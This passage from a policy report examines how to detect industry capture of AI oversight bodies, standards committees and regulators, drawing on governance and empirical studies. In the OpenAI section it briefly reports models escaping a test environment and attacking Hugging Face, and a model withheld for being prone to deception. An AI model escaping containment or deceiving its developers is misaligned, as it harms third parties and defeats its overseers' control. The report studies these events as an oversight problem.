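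Ties to several AI companies may not cancel out. A drug adviser who works for two rivals may have little to gain from helping either, but an investor in data centres gains when the whole industry grows, and could dislike a safety rule that slowed every developer equally.

The nonprofit has the largest financial interest. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain estimated in September 2026 that the stake was worth between $190 billion and $221.5 billion. At that valuation, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit at least $1.9 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in the following year. The committee's members do not personally receive this money, and under the rules they must ignore it when making safety decisions. But the nonprofit's grants depend on this one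 company, so it has a strong reason to want the company to do well.

The company must also supply the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs. In November 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition proposed five indicators for judging the new structure. In a later report, it treated the committee's staffing as a key indicator and found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any dedicated staff. Without such staff, the committee could depend on the people it oversees for information.

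### What the committee has done

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said it had met no resistance. The public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

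The break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face is more troubling. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the platform. OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating with one another in May, and people handling suspicious activity in late June had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these problems. If nobody did, the committee lacked the information rather than ignored it. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

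OpenAI was also late in publishing an update to its written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It had said it would update the framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, so that suitable safeguards would be in place. By September 2026, it had designated its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity but had not published the update. It paused part of Astra's training and testing and promised new safeguards. An outsider can check such a lapse against published documents but cannot tell from them whether the committee objected.

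Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones. He gives the company credit but calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". The decision is evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about the committee, because managers may have decided before the committee needed to.

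The committee also depends on safety staff who are willing to speak up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that it had done so in July, and OpenAI says the team remains. In October, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside evaluators. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

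The three deny leaking information or working with outsiders beyond their mandates. They are parties to the dispute, so their letter alone doesn't show that OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns. But when a part-time committee loses several people who could bring it bad news, that is an early warning sign whatever the reason. A published response from the committee would be reassuring.

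### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five trustees and is further removed from the company's finances than the OpenAI nonprofit is from OpenAI's. Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company, which rules out the kind of interest the nonprofit has. Trustees could still be paid for serving, so an observer would also want to know what they earn and who pays them. Anthropic also says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. This gives the company some influence over who joins, and how much depends on whether trustees ever appoint someone it opposes.

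The trust elects directors through a special class of shares with no economic value. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on its seven-member board. Appointing this majority is the trust's main use of its power so far. More recently, the trustees have added former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

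The directors the trust chooses also owe the company the usual duties of a director. Outsiders can see who the trust appoints but not how those directors vote. If all four always agreed with management, that could mean the trust had chosen well or that it had chosen people unlikely to object.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it makes the trust's independence depend partly on how votes are distributed among stockholders.

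That distribution may change as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. The Information reported a plan to give the founders shares with extra votes, which could protect them from outside investors. If those votes count towards the supermajority, the founders would have more say over the trust's future. They might use that power to defend the trust against investors who wanted higher profits, or to weaken the trust themselves. Either way, a change in the voting rules is visible in company filings before anyone has used it, so it is a good early warning sign.

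### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike the other two, Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including some AI-generated material, and has no power over the release of Meta's AI models. It is useful here mainly because it has existed since 2020 and publishes much more of its work than they do.

Meta set up a separate trust to pay for its Oversight Board, with $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta selected the original trustees and the board's first co-chairs, and the co-chairs then helped it choose the other early members. The board now has a larger role in finding new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case.

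Meta has already handed over the trust's money, so it cannot easily punish the board immediately after an unwelcome ruling. But when the money runs low, Meta can decide whether to add more, much as industry and Congress periodically renegotiate the FDA's fees. A late, shorter or smaller commitment would be an early sign of pressure, particularly after a run of critical decisions, though it would be ambiguous in a year when Meta was cutting costs everywhere.

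The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader policy recommendations do not. The board has overturned Meta in most of the cases it has decided. That rate doesn't measure independence very well, because the board picks cases it considers difficult or important.

Recommendations from Meta's Oversight Board can influence the company's policy on AI content. In February 2024, the board ruled on an altered video of President Biden and called Meta's manipulated media policy, which covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said, incoherent. Meta widened its approach that spring and began labelling more AI-generated content.

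In January 2025, however, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct without first asking the board for a formal policy opinion. In April, the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. This suggests a warning sign that would not appear in membership lists or accounts. A company can stop referring important questions to its overseer even if it leaves the overseer's powers and budget untouched. The number of policy questions Meta refers to the board each year is public, and a decline during a period of major changes would deserve attention.

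### What outsiders can and cannot see

For all three bodies, an outsider can track appointments, departures and many of the members' other jobs. Company announcements also show how many members sit on the company's board, and legal agreements sometimes set a date by which that number must fall. It takes little judgement to check these signs, such as whether OpenAI had a second nonprofit-only director by a given date.

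Much less is public about how the bodies use their powers. OpenAI has not released the contract that contains the committee's approval right, the board resolution that defines its authority or the agreement on staff and resources. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to use the annual public report required by the restructuring agreements to disclose these powers, explain when the committee has used them and give figures for its funding and staff. Figures would be more useful than a description because others could compare them from year to year.

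Outsiders can see only some of members' investments. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and its board can decide whether a director's outside interest compromises independence. Anthropic's rule against trustees holding a stake is easier to understand, but outsiders rely on the company to report that trustees follow it.

Repeating Pham-Kanter's study would require voting records as well as complete lists of interests. She could link ties to votes because the FDA published each member's vote and disclosed interests. Meta's board publishes its decisions and often describes a minority view, but it does not say which members held it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how individual members or trustees vote. If OpenAI's committee released the date of each delay request, each member's vote and any recusals, even a year or two later, researchers could begin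 to check whether members with commercial ties are less willing to stop a model.

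## Can changes in who drafts rules and standards reveal industry control?

An oversight body can apply its rules faithfully and still serve industry if industry decided what the rules would require. Most research on this comes from the United States, where federal agencies keep public records of who contacted them about a rule and how its text changed. These records show who had access more clearly than they show whether access changed a rule, or whether the change was bad.

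### From agenda to final text

A rule begins when someone gets it onto an agency's agenda. Congress often does this, but *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) cites a study in which statutes specifically required fewer than half of the rules examined. Businesses and trade associations had often asked for the others.

Agency staff collect information, talk informally to people who know the subject, and write a draft. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must publish the draft as a proposed rule and let anyone comment in writing. It must consider the comments but need not follow them. It then issues the final text. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews significant rules before the agency proposes them and again before it finalises them.

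Influence is harder to measure the earlier it happens. Outsiders can compare a proposed rule with the final one, but they can't see the draft that staff would have written if nobody had spoken to them first. If a company talks an agency out of proposing a rule, there is no text to compare. In a 2012 article on ex parte lobbying (conversations off the public record), Yackee argues that interest groups help write some proposals and block others. Her evidence came from a survey of people who had lobbied early, and they may overrate their success.

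### Industry contacts before air pollution rules

The best figures on the stage before a rule is proposed come from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011). The study covers 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009, each for one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA had logged many of the contacts it had before proposing each rule, although the law did not require it to. Law students sorted the entries by date, type and sender.

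The EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups before it proposed each rule. Industry had 84 informal contacts per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, and another 86 written exchanges that followed formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts per rule and public interest groups had 0.7. On these averages, industry had about 120 informal contacts for each contact from a public interest group, though the article gives the ratio as at least 170.

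Some of this imbalance was unavoidable. The law required the EPA to base its limits for existing plants on the cleanest 12% in each industry, and the plants had the data. But industry also used the early stage to propose rules of its own. Wagner and colleagues quote a company official who spent about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact".

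Industry also submitted 81% of the public comments. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The students read the EPA's account of the significant comments on each rule and recorded whether the agency had responded by weakening the rule, strengthening it or refusing to change it. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule and the EPA made 13 changes. Of the changes, 83% weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

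The number of industry requests explains part of that 83%, but industry's requests were also more successful. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The difference could be due to favouritism, or public interest groups may have asked for bigger changes. An agency also has a legal reason to prefer deletions, because if it adds a substantial new requirement that the public had no chance to comment on, it may have to start the comment process again.

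The study has several weaknesses. The students often disagreed about how to classify changes, particularly those that favoured public interest groups. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule. An agency that expects pressure might also propose a stricter rule than it wants so that it can make concessions later.

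Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because people generally considered it resistant to the usual forms of capture, such as job offers and cosy relationships. If they are right, a rule can come to favour industry even if nobody at the agency is compromised, because industry has the data and can pay people to attend. Warning signs in the drafting process could therefore reveal a problem that a register of job moves and investments would miss.

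Public interest groups largely determined when these rules appeared, but industry had far more say in their content. The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders, after lawsuits over missed deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believe public interest groups filed most or all of those lawsuits. The EPA later revised about 70% of the rules at least once, and it made most of the revisions without public comment.

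### Do business comments change final rules?

Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the most cited study of the comment stage, covers more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent about 57% of the comments, according to Wagner and colleagues, and public interest groups sent 6%. Only business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

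Yackee does not think this shows that business has captured rulemaking. In a later study of 36 Department of Transportation rules, she found that businesses participated heavily and seemed to influence some rules but did not dominate. State and local officials also commented, and she suggests their information kept the agency from relying on one side. In another study, agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given them clear instructions. Both findings are relevant to AI because statutes are often vague and few public bodies have the expertise to contradict a developer.

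Lobbying can still influence a rule after the comment period closes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. Rules that were lobbied tended to change more during the review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. A second study by the same pair, which Yackee summarises, found that rules lobbied at this stage changed by an average of 18% between draft and final version.

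Contentious rules probably attract more lobbying and also need more changes, so lobbying may not cause all of the association between the two. That explains less well the difference between business and public interest groups, unless the two groups lobby on different kinds of rules.

### What matching text can and cannot show

Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to measure how rules changed during review. They compared the drafts that agencies submitted with the rules that came out, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) used similar software to measure how much of each interest group's wording in comments submitted between 2000 and 2016 ended up in final rules.

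The method is to find runs of words that appear in both a comment and the final rule. A careful researcher first removes wording that was already in the proposal, because commenters quote the proposal when they object to it. The remaining shared wording is good evidence that the agency used the comment, or that the agency and the commenter copied from the same source.

Other programs compare meaning. They turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists, and then calculate the cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the two lists. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. But a rule's effect may depend on one word. If a draft requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and the final version allows 30, the score will be very high because nearly all of the text is the same, even though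 developers have twice as long to report.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used AI to divide EPA rules into separate legal duties, match 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the duties they addressed, and classify what happened to each duty. When they checked samples by hand, they found that the AI had done well at finding duties and matching comments, but the similarity scores did not reliably separate editorial changes from changes of substance. For AI rules, a person who understands the subject would have to read the changes to tell the two apart.

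Their results also make comments look less influential. The EPA revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Duties that commenters opposed were no more likely to change than duties they supported. Most of the revisions were to duties that no commenter in the sample had addressed.

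Revisions that nobody publicly requested may be the most interesting to a monitor. Agency staff may have had second thoughts or corrected their own mistakes, but someone could also have asked for the change in private. If such a revision weakened an AI rule, it would be reasonable to ask the drafters where the idea came from.

The number of times an agency cites a group's comments is easy to count but doesn't reliably show that group's influence. Fan and Yao describe a study by Love (2026) of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of citations came with no responsive change to the rule. Agencies cite comments partly to show a court that they considered them, so an agency may cite a company often and still reject all of its arguments.

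### Persuasion by good evidence

Even an exact match between a company's comment and a rule may be innocent. Dwidar and Thomas note that agency officials often look for suggested language and copy it word for word. A comment might correct a technical error or supply a measurement that only the company could make. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. If businesses provide better evidence, agencies should follow their comments more often.

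Tran and colleagues checked part of this explanation for AI. They collected 40 federal requests for comment on AI policy that had led to a government response, and kept 2,664 comments after removing short ones and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. About half of the comments from businesses cited their own work, a share not reliably different from that of the other groups. Five per cent of the organisations, a mixture of companies, universities, civil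 society groups and trade associations, made 55% of the self-citations.

So an agency that mostly followed business comments on AI could not easily justify doing so by the number of sources they cited. But a citation count is a crude measure of evidence. An engineer's account of how a safeguard fails in practice may cite nothing and still be more useful than 20 references. Companies may also give their best evidence in meetings, or leave the documentation to their trade associations, which cited legal and government sources much more often than individual firms did. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any of the comments had an effect, since many of the requests have not yet led to rules.

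Evidence can help show whether a company persuaded the drafters or pressured them. If drafters accept a change a company proposed, they should be able to say what information convinced them, and an outside expert should be able to check it. They should also accept equally well-supported changes from people who want stricter rules.

### Who can afford consensus?

Much of the detail in AI regulation will come from standards committees, which work differently from agencies. A European committee such as JTC 21 is formally made up of national delegations. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send the delegates and nominate experts to the working groups that draft the standards. Most of these experts come from organisations willing to pay for their time and travel, and often for a seat on the national committee.

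The committees try to work by consensus, usually defined as general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The word "sustained" matters in practice because keeping up an objection takes staff time. A company with two full-time standards specialists can repeat an objection at every meeting for three years, while a consumer group that shares one expert among five committees may object once and then miss the meeting at which the committee settles the point.

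Each working group has a convenor, who runs the meetings, and the drafts have project leaders or editors. Editors have a further advantage because their wording stays unless someone notices a problem and persuades the others to change it. Counting only seats would give an editor the same weight as an expert who never attends.

Companies can also prepare their positions outside the body that writes a standard. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied the committee that writes standards for mobile phone networks. Firms with more connections to other firms through outside industry consortia contributed more to the new specifications. As with federal rules, the committee's records would show only the last part of the process.

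The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Anyone can join a working group's email list for free, which removes some of the barriers to taking part. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied what happened at the IETF as the internet became commercially valuable. He estimated each group's commercial share from the addresses of people who emailed its list, and measured how long drafts took to reach agreement.

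Standards took much longer to finish in 2003 than in 1993. Simcoe compared them with documents that went through the same organisation but did not become official standards, so companies had less reason to fight over them. As commercial participation grew, the standards took longer to finish but the other documents did not. This suggests conflict over who would profit, since a general increase in paperwork or technical difficulty should have slowed both.

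This result makes delays hard to use as a sign of industry control, because they came from companies disagreeing with one another. A committee controlled by a few companies with the same interests might finish its work quickly. Simcoe measured speed, so his results also cannot show whether the finished standards were good for the public.

### Accounting standard setters and their former careers

Research on accounting examines the content of standards more directly. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body whose standards US listed companies must follow. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) examined whether board members' backgrounds predicted the kind of standards the board proposed.

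Allen and Ramanna rated each proposal on two qualities that accountants want in a standard, reliability and relevance, which often conflict. Other people can verify reliable figures, while relevant figures help investors make decisions. The price a company paid for an asset is easy to verify but may be out of date. An estimate of what the asset would fetch today is more relevant but leaves more room for judgement. Allen and Ramanna based their ratings on the comment letters that the largest audit firms had written about each proposal.

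FASB members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that reduced reliability and increased relevance, partly because they favoured current market values. The result did not depend on any one member. Full-time members have to cut their ties with former employers, so a current financial interest is unlikely to explain it. They may have brought a way of thinking with them, much as the SEC's reviewers seem to have trusted their old firms' audits.

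This falls short of showing capture, because many investors want current values and a board has to give up some reliability to provide them. The ratings also came from audit firms, which have interests of their own. But the study suggests that a change in members' backgrounds can be an early sign of a change in standards, since an observer can see a new appointment well before the board publishes its next proposal.

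### The make-up of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, sorted 143 members of JTC 21 by employer in *Bias Baked In* (2025). Companies and consultancies employed 55% of them, and civil society organisations employed 9%.

The count is useful because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the committee's experts, but it is an imprecise measure of industry influence. It includes all consultants in industry, although some advise AI developers and others work for the public sector or for companies that buy AI. It may also miss some industry ties, since a university researcher can have a grant from a developer. The count shows who belongs to the committee, which is only weak evidence of who writes the drafts.

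A business majority like JTC 21's 55% is also normal, since businesses sent most of the comments in both the Yackees' sample and the air pollution study. A rise from 55% to 70% over two years would be more informative, as would a much higher business share among editors than among members. A single count of members is not enough to calculate either.

Companies do not vote on European standards. National standards bodies approve the finished texts, and since a 2022 reform only those from the EU and the European Economic Area decide on standards that the European Commission has requested. EU law also gives organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses a right to take part, and the Commission helps fund them. These rules limit formal control by companies, including American ones. They do less to limit influence over drafting, because a national body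 voting at the end can do little more than accept or reject a text that the experts have already written.

The Commission provides another check, because a standard carries its legal presumption only once it has been cited in the EU's official journal, and the Commission can refuse to cite it. A refusal would be disruptive when companies are waiting for the standard, so this check is probably weaker when the work is late.

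### The EU code of practice

The EU used a different procedure for the most capable models. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

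Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, besides the meetings open to everyone. Campaigners complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The AI Office had a practical reason for the workshops, because only the developers could say how some of the proposed measures would work inside their companies. The air pollution rules depended on industry for information in the same way. Detailed minutes of the workshops would help outsiders see whether the companies explained technical problems or negotiated over how strict the code should be.

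Wagner and colleagues lacked an early text to compare with the final one, but the published drafts provide one. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. In one of the most disputed changes, the third draft moved it to a list of further risks that they might consider. The four risks that remained compulsory were cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

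The change reduced what developers had to do, but there was a legal argument for it. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and far simpler systems can also discriminate. The final version partly reversed the change. It kept the four compulsory risks but required developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying any other systemic risks from their models. Comparing only the second and third drafts would therefore exaggerate the loss.

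OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that it did not get everything it wanted, but it does not show that the code is strict, because a company may reject even mild rules. To establish whether industry caused a particular change, a researcher would need to know who asked for it, what evidence they gave and which similar requests the chairs turned down.

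### Late standards and later duties

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025 for delivering the AI Act's standards. By late 2025, only one of the main drafts, on quality management, had reached the public enquiry stage. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish six delayed drafts, and a standard that did well at the enquiry stage could be published without a further formal vote.

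A small drafting group can work faster than a large committee, but each member has more influence and outsiders have fewer chances to object. The names and employers of the people in these groups therefore matter more than the make-up of JTC 21 as a whole.

The Commission gave the late standards as a reason for postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the postponement in June 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). For some types of system, the duties were delayed 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For others, they were delayed 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

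Companies hold most of the seats on JTC 21, and those that wanted more time benefited from its slow progress. This gives them a motive for delay, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected AI companies of deliberately slowing standards work. But nobody has shown that this happened at JTC 21. The committee had about two years to write standards for a new and fast-changing technology, while a normal European standard often takes around three. There were also political reasons to postpone. Birhane and colleagues point out that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was openly calling for deregulation by October 2025.

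### Signs that can be counted

If a committee publishes its members and their employers, industry's share of seats is easy to calculate. The share should be calculated separately for convenors, editors and members of small drafting groups, and consultants should have to name their main clients. Business majorities are common, so a rise in industry's share is a better warning sign than a high share. The most worrying change would be for companies to take over the drafting roles while the overall membership stayed the same, because a count of all members would not show it.

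Meetings with industry before publication are another early sign. The air pollution rules show that many such meetings can be normal, particularly if the law requires data that only companies have. It would help to record the subject of each meeting and whether a company supplied draft wording, and to count the drafters' meetings with independent experts on the same subject. This sign can't be used if an AI body stops logging its early contacts, so the end of a published log is itself worth noticing.

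Changes between drafts take more work to measure. Someone has to list the substantive changes and decide whether each one weakens or strengthens the rule, preferably with a second reader who does not see the first reader's answers. The proportion of weakening changes can mislead, because it depends on how many people asked for them and how strict the first draft was. A better measure compares the success rates of requests to weaken the rule and requests to strengthen it. In an AI code, a gap between these rates like the one in the air pollution study would be a reason to examine the rejected requests, and a gap that widened with each new version would be more serious. This sign appears before the rule is final, so there may still be time to object.

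Delay is the easiest of these signs to measure but the hardest to interpret. Simcoe's results suggest that it can come from rivalry between companies, and at JTC 21 it may have come mostly from an unrealistic deadline. Delay is more suspicious if the same participants keep reopening settled points, or if companies that cite late standards when asking lawmakers for more time also employ the people responsible for finishing those standards. The minutes and drafting assignments that would reveal this are mostly private, so outsiders usually cannot tell who held up a standard.

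## What do enforcement records reveal, and how late?

Outsiders can usually find out more about an agency's penalties than about who drafted its rules. But the number of penalties is hard to interpret. It is roughly the number of violations, times the share the agency detects, times the share of detected violations it punishes. If companies commit 200 violations, and the agency detects half and punishes half of those, it issues 50 penalties. A fall to 25 could mean that violations halved, that staff cuts halved detection, or that the agency chose to punish only a quarter of the violations it detected. Penalties could also fall because a change in the law made some of the old violations legal. A lenient agency might even issue more penalties than a strict one, if companies break more rules when they expect mild treatment.

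To separate leniency from the other explanations, researchers need to know how another competent overseer would have judged the same company. The team in Gujarat found this out by repeating auditors' pollution readings. American banking allows a similar comparison because two official supervisors have examined the same banks for many years.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, final version 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied state-chartered banks. Each has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18.

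Congress introduced the rotation to spare banks two examinations in one year, but it also created something close to an experiment. A bank can normally change supervisors by changing its charter, so a supervisor might seem lenient only because healthy banks chose it. Under the rotation, agencies take turns examining a bank, whatever its condition.

Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium or block a merger. The team obtained ratings from 1996 to 2010 and in effect estimated

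R = a + q + βF + e

where R is a bank's rating, a is that bank's usual level, q captures conditions affecting all banks in the same quarter, F is 1 after a federal examination and 0 after a state one, and e is everything else. The coefficient β is therefore the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank.

Federal examiners consistently rated banks more harshly than state examiners did, by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The average bank's rating therefore worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

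The true gap may be larger, because some banks seem to have adjusted their accounts in the six months before a federal examination. While a federal examiner was in charge, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so federal strictness does not appear to have restricted credit, at least in the short run.

### Did the gap predict failure?

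A gap between two supervisors does not show which of them is right, and federal examiners might have been too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the banks.

The gap was about 40% larger in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. Banks in states with large gaps also repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 financial crisis. But these comparisons mostly cover the same years as the ratings, so they cannot establish that leniency came before the failures.

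A second test examined whether the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings predicted its later becoming a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. A gap one standard deviation larger raised the likelihood by 40%. The result held after the team controlled for the bank's average past rating, since a weak bank might both divide examiners and deteriorate later, and for the size of past disagreements in either direction, since examiners might disagree more about complicated banks. The test therefore linked later trouble to state examiners being more lenient than federal ones, rather than to disagreement in general.

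However, examiners themselves decide which banks are problem banks, so the test used past ratings to predict later ratings. The team used problem-bank status as the outcome because too few banks failed for a direct test. Problem banks are much more likely to fail than others, but the evidence that a bank's own rating gap predicts its failure is indirect.

Before the rotation began, many state-chartered banks faced both supervisors at every examination. As a further check, the team compared these banks with similar banks and savings institutions under purely federal supervision, for two years before and after the change. Once the supervisors began taking turns, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Reducing the stricter supervisor's visits seems to have made supervision more lenient overall.

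### Why state examiners were more lenient

The local economy had the largest effect. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% larger. State examiners may have wanted to protect local jobs and lending, which would have made them most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. They may have been responding to their state's voters instead of its banks, so this is not clearly capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

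Examiners' skill also seems to have mattered. States that spent a larger share of their supervisory budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. If the same is true of AI oversight, an institute could hire more people and still become more lenient if it lost its experienced testers.

To test the revolving door, the team collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and calculated how many in each state later found jobs in finance. The gap was smaller in states where many examiners moved, the opposite of what we would expect if hopes of such jobs had caused the leniency. The team attributes this to banks and other financial firms hiring capable examiners, who find more faults. But a state average cannot show whether examiners favoured the particular banks that later hired them, and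 the patent and credit-rating studies did find leniency towards future employers.

Fees are harder to rule out as a reason for the state examiners' leniency. State supervisors charge banks in proportion to their assets, while the two federal agencies charge nothing for these examinations. State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which pay the most. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so fees, local jobs or complexity could each explain the extra leniency.

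In the abstract of an earlier draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The final abstract reports no support for explanations based on self-interest, including the revolving door. The gap in ratings hardly changed between versions, with federal supervisors downgrading about twice as often in both. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) also uses the rotation, to study the effects of strict supervision during the 2008 crisis. Comparing two supervisors seems much more useful for finding leniency than for explaining its causes.

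### Avoiding decisions that provoke complaints

The rotation shows leniency in decisions that examiners had to make. An overseer can also be lenient by not opening a case, a possibility that complicated the SEC studies.

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2009) studied this in US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission can open a formal review and lower customers' bills. If the commission does nothing, the utility keeps the savings.

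In Leaver's model, commissioners want to make good decisions but also want to look competent to future employers and colleagues. The utility knows its costs better than they do. It will complain publicly (or "squawk") if a commissioner wrongly treats it harshly, but will keep quiet about a mistake in its favour. Less able commissioners therefore have a reason to leave the utility alone, since nobody will notice if doing so is a mistake. They become too generous even without a bribe or a job offer.

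Leaver could distinguish fear of criticism from capture because the two theories predict opposite effects of long terms in office. Long terms should make commissioners more lenient if companies buy favours, because there is more time to build a corrupt relationship, but stricter if commissioners fear criticism, because they will not need to impress an employer for years. Leaver sets the weight of reputation, relative to the satisfaction of making a good decision, at 1/[(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1], where T is the length of the term in years and i is the discount rate. At a 5% discount rate, the weight is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term.

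The data covered 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In the 2007 working paper, Leaver estimated that lengthening a term from five years to six raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points where utilities' operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. An extra year was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household. These results contradict the capture prediction and are consistent with the fear-of-criticism explanation.

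A simpler comparison gives a similar but less certain result. Five states changed their commissioners' terms during the period, and four of them ended with shorter ones. In these five states, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. The difference between the two declines was significant only at the 10% level. The records did not consistently show whether the commission or the utility had requested a review, so some reviews were probably requests for higher prices.

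AI testers may face similar pressure. A developer knows its model better than any outside tester and can publicly refute a false alarm, but it has little reason to announce that a tester missed a fault. An institute that fears being refuted might therefore test only what a developer suggests or report only what it can prove conclusively. Short terms for its leaders, which reformers often recommend as protection against capture, could make this worse. It would help to record how many investigations a body opens on its own initiative and how many it opens only after a scandal puts pressure on it to act.

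### Prices that followed political money

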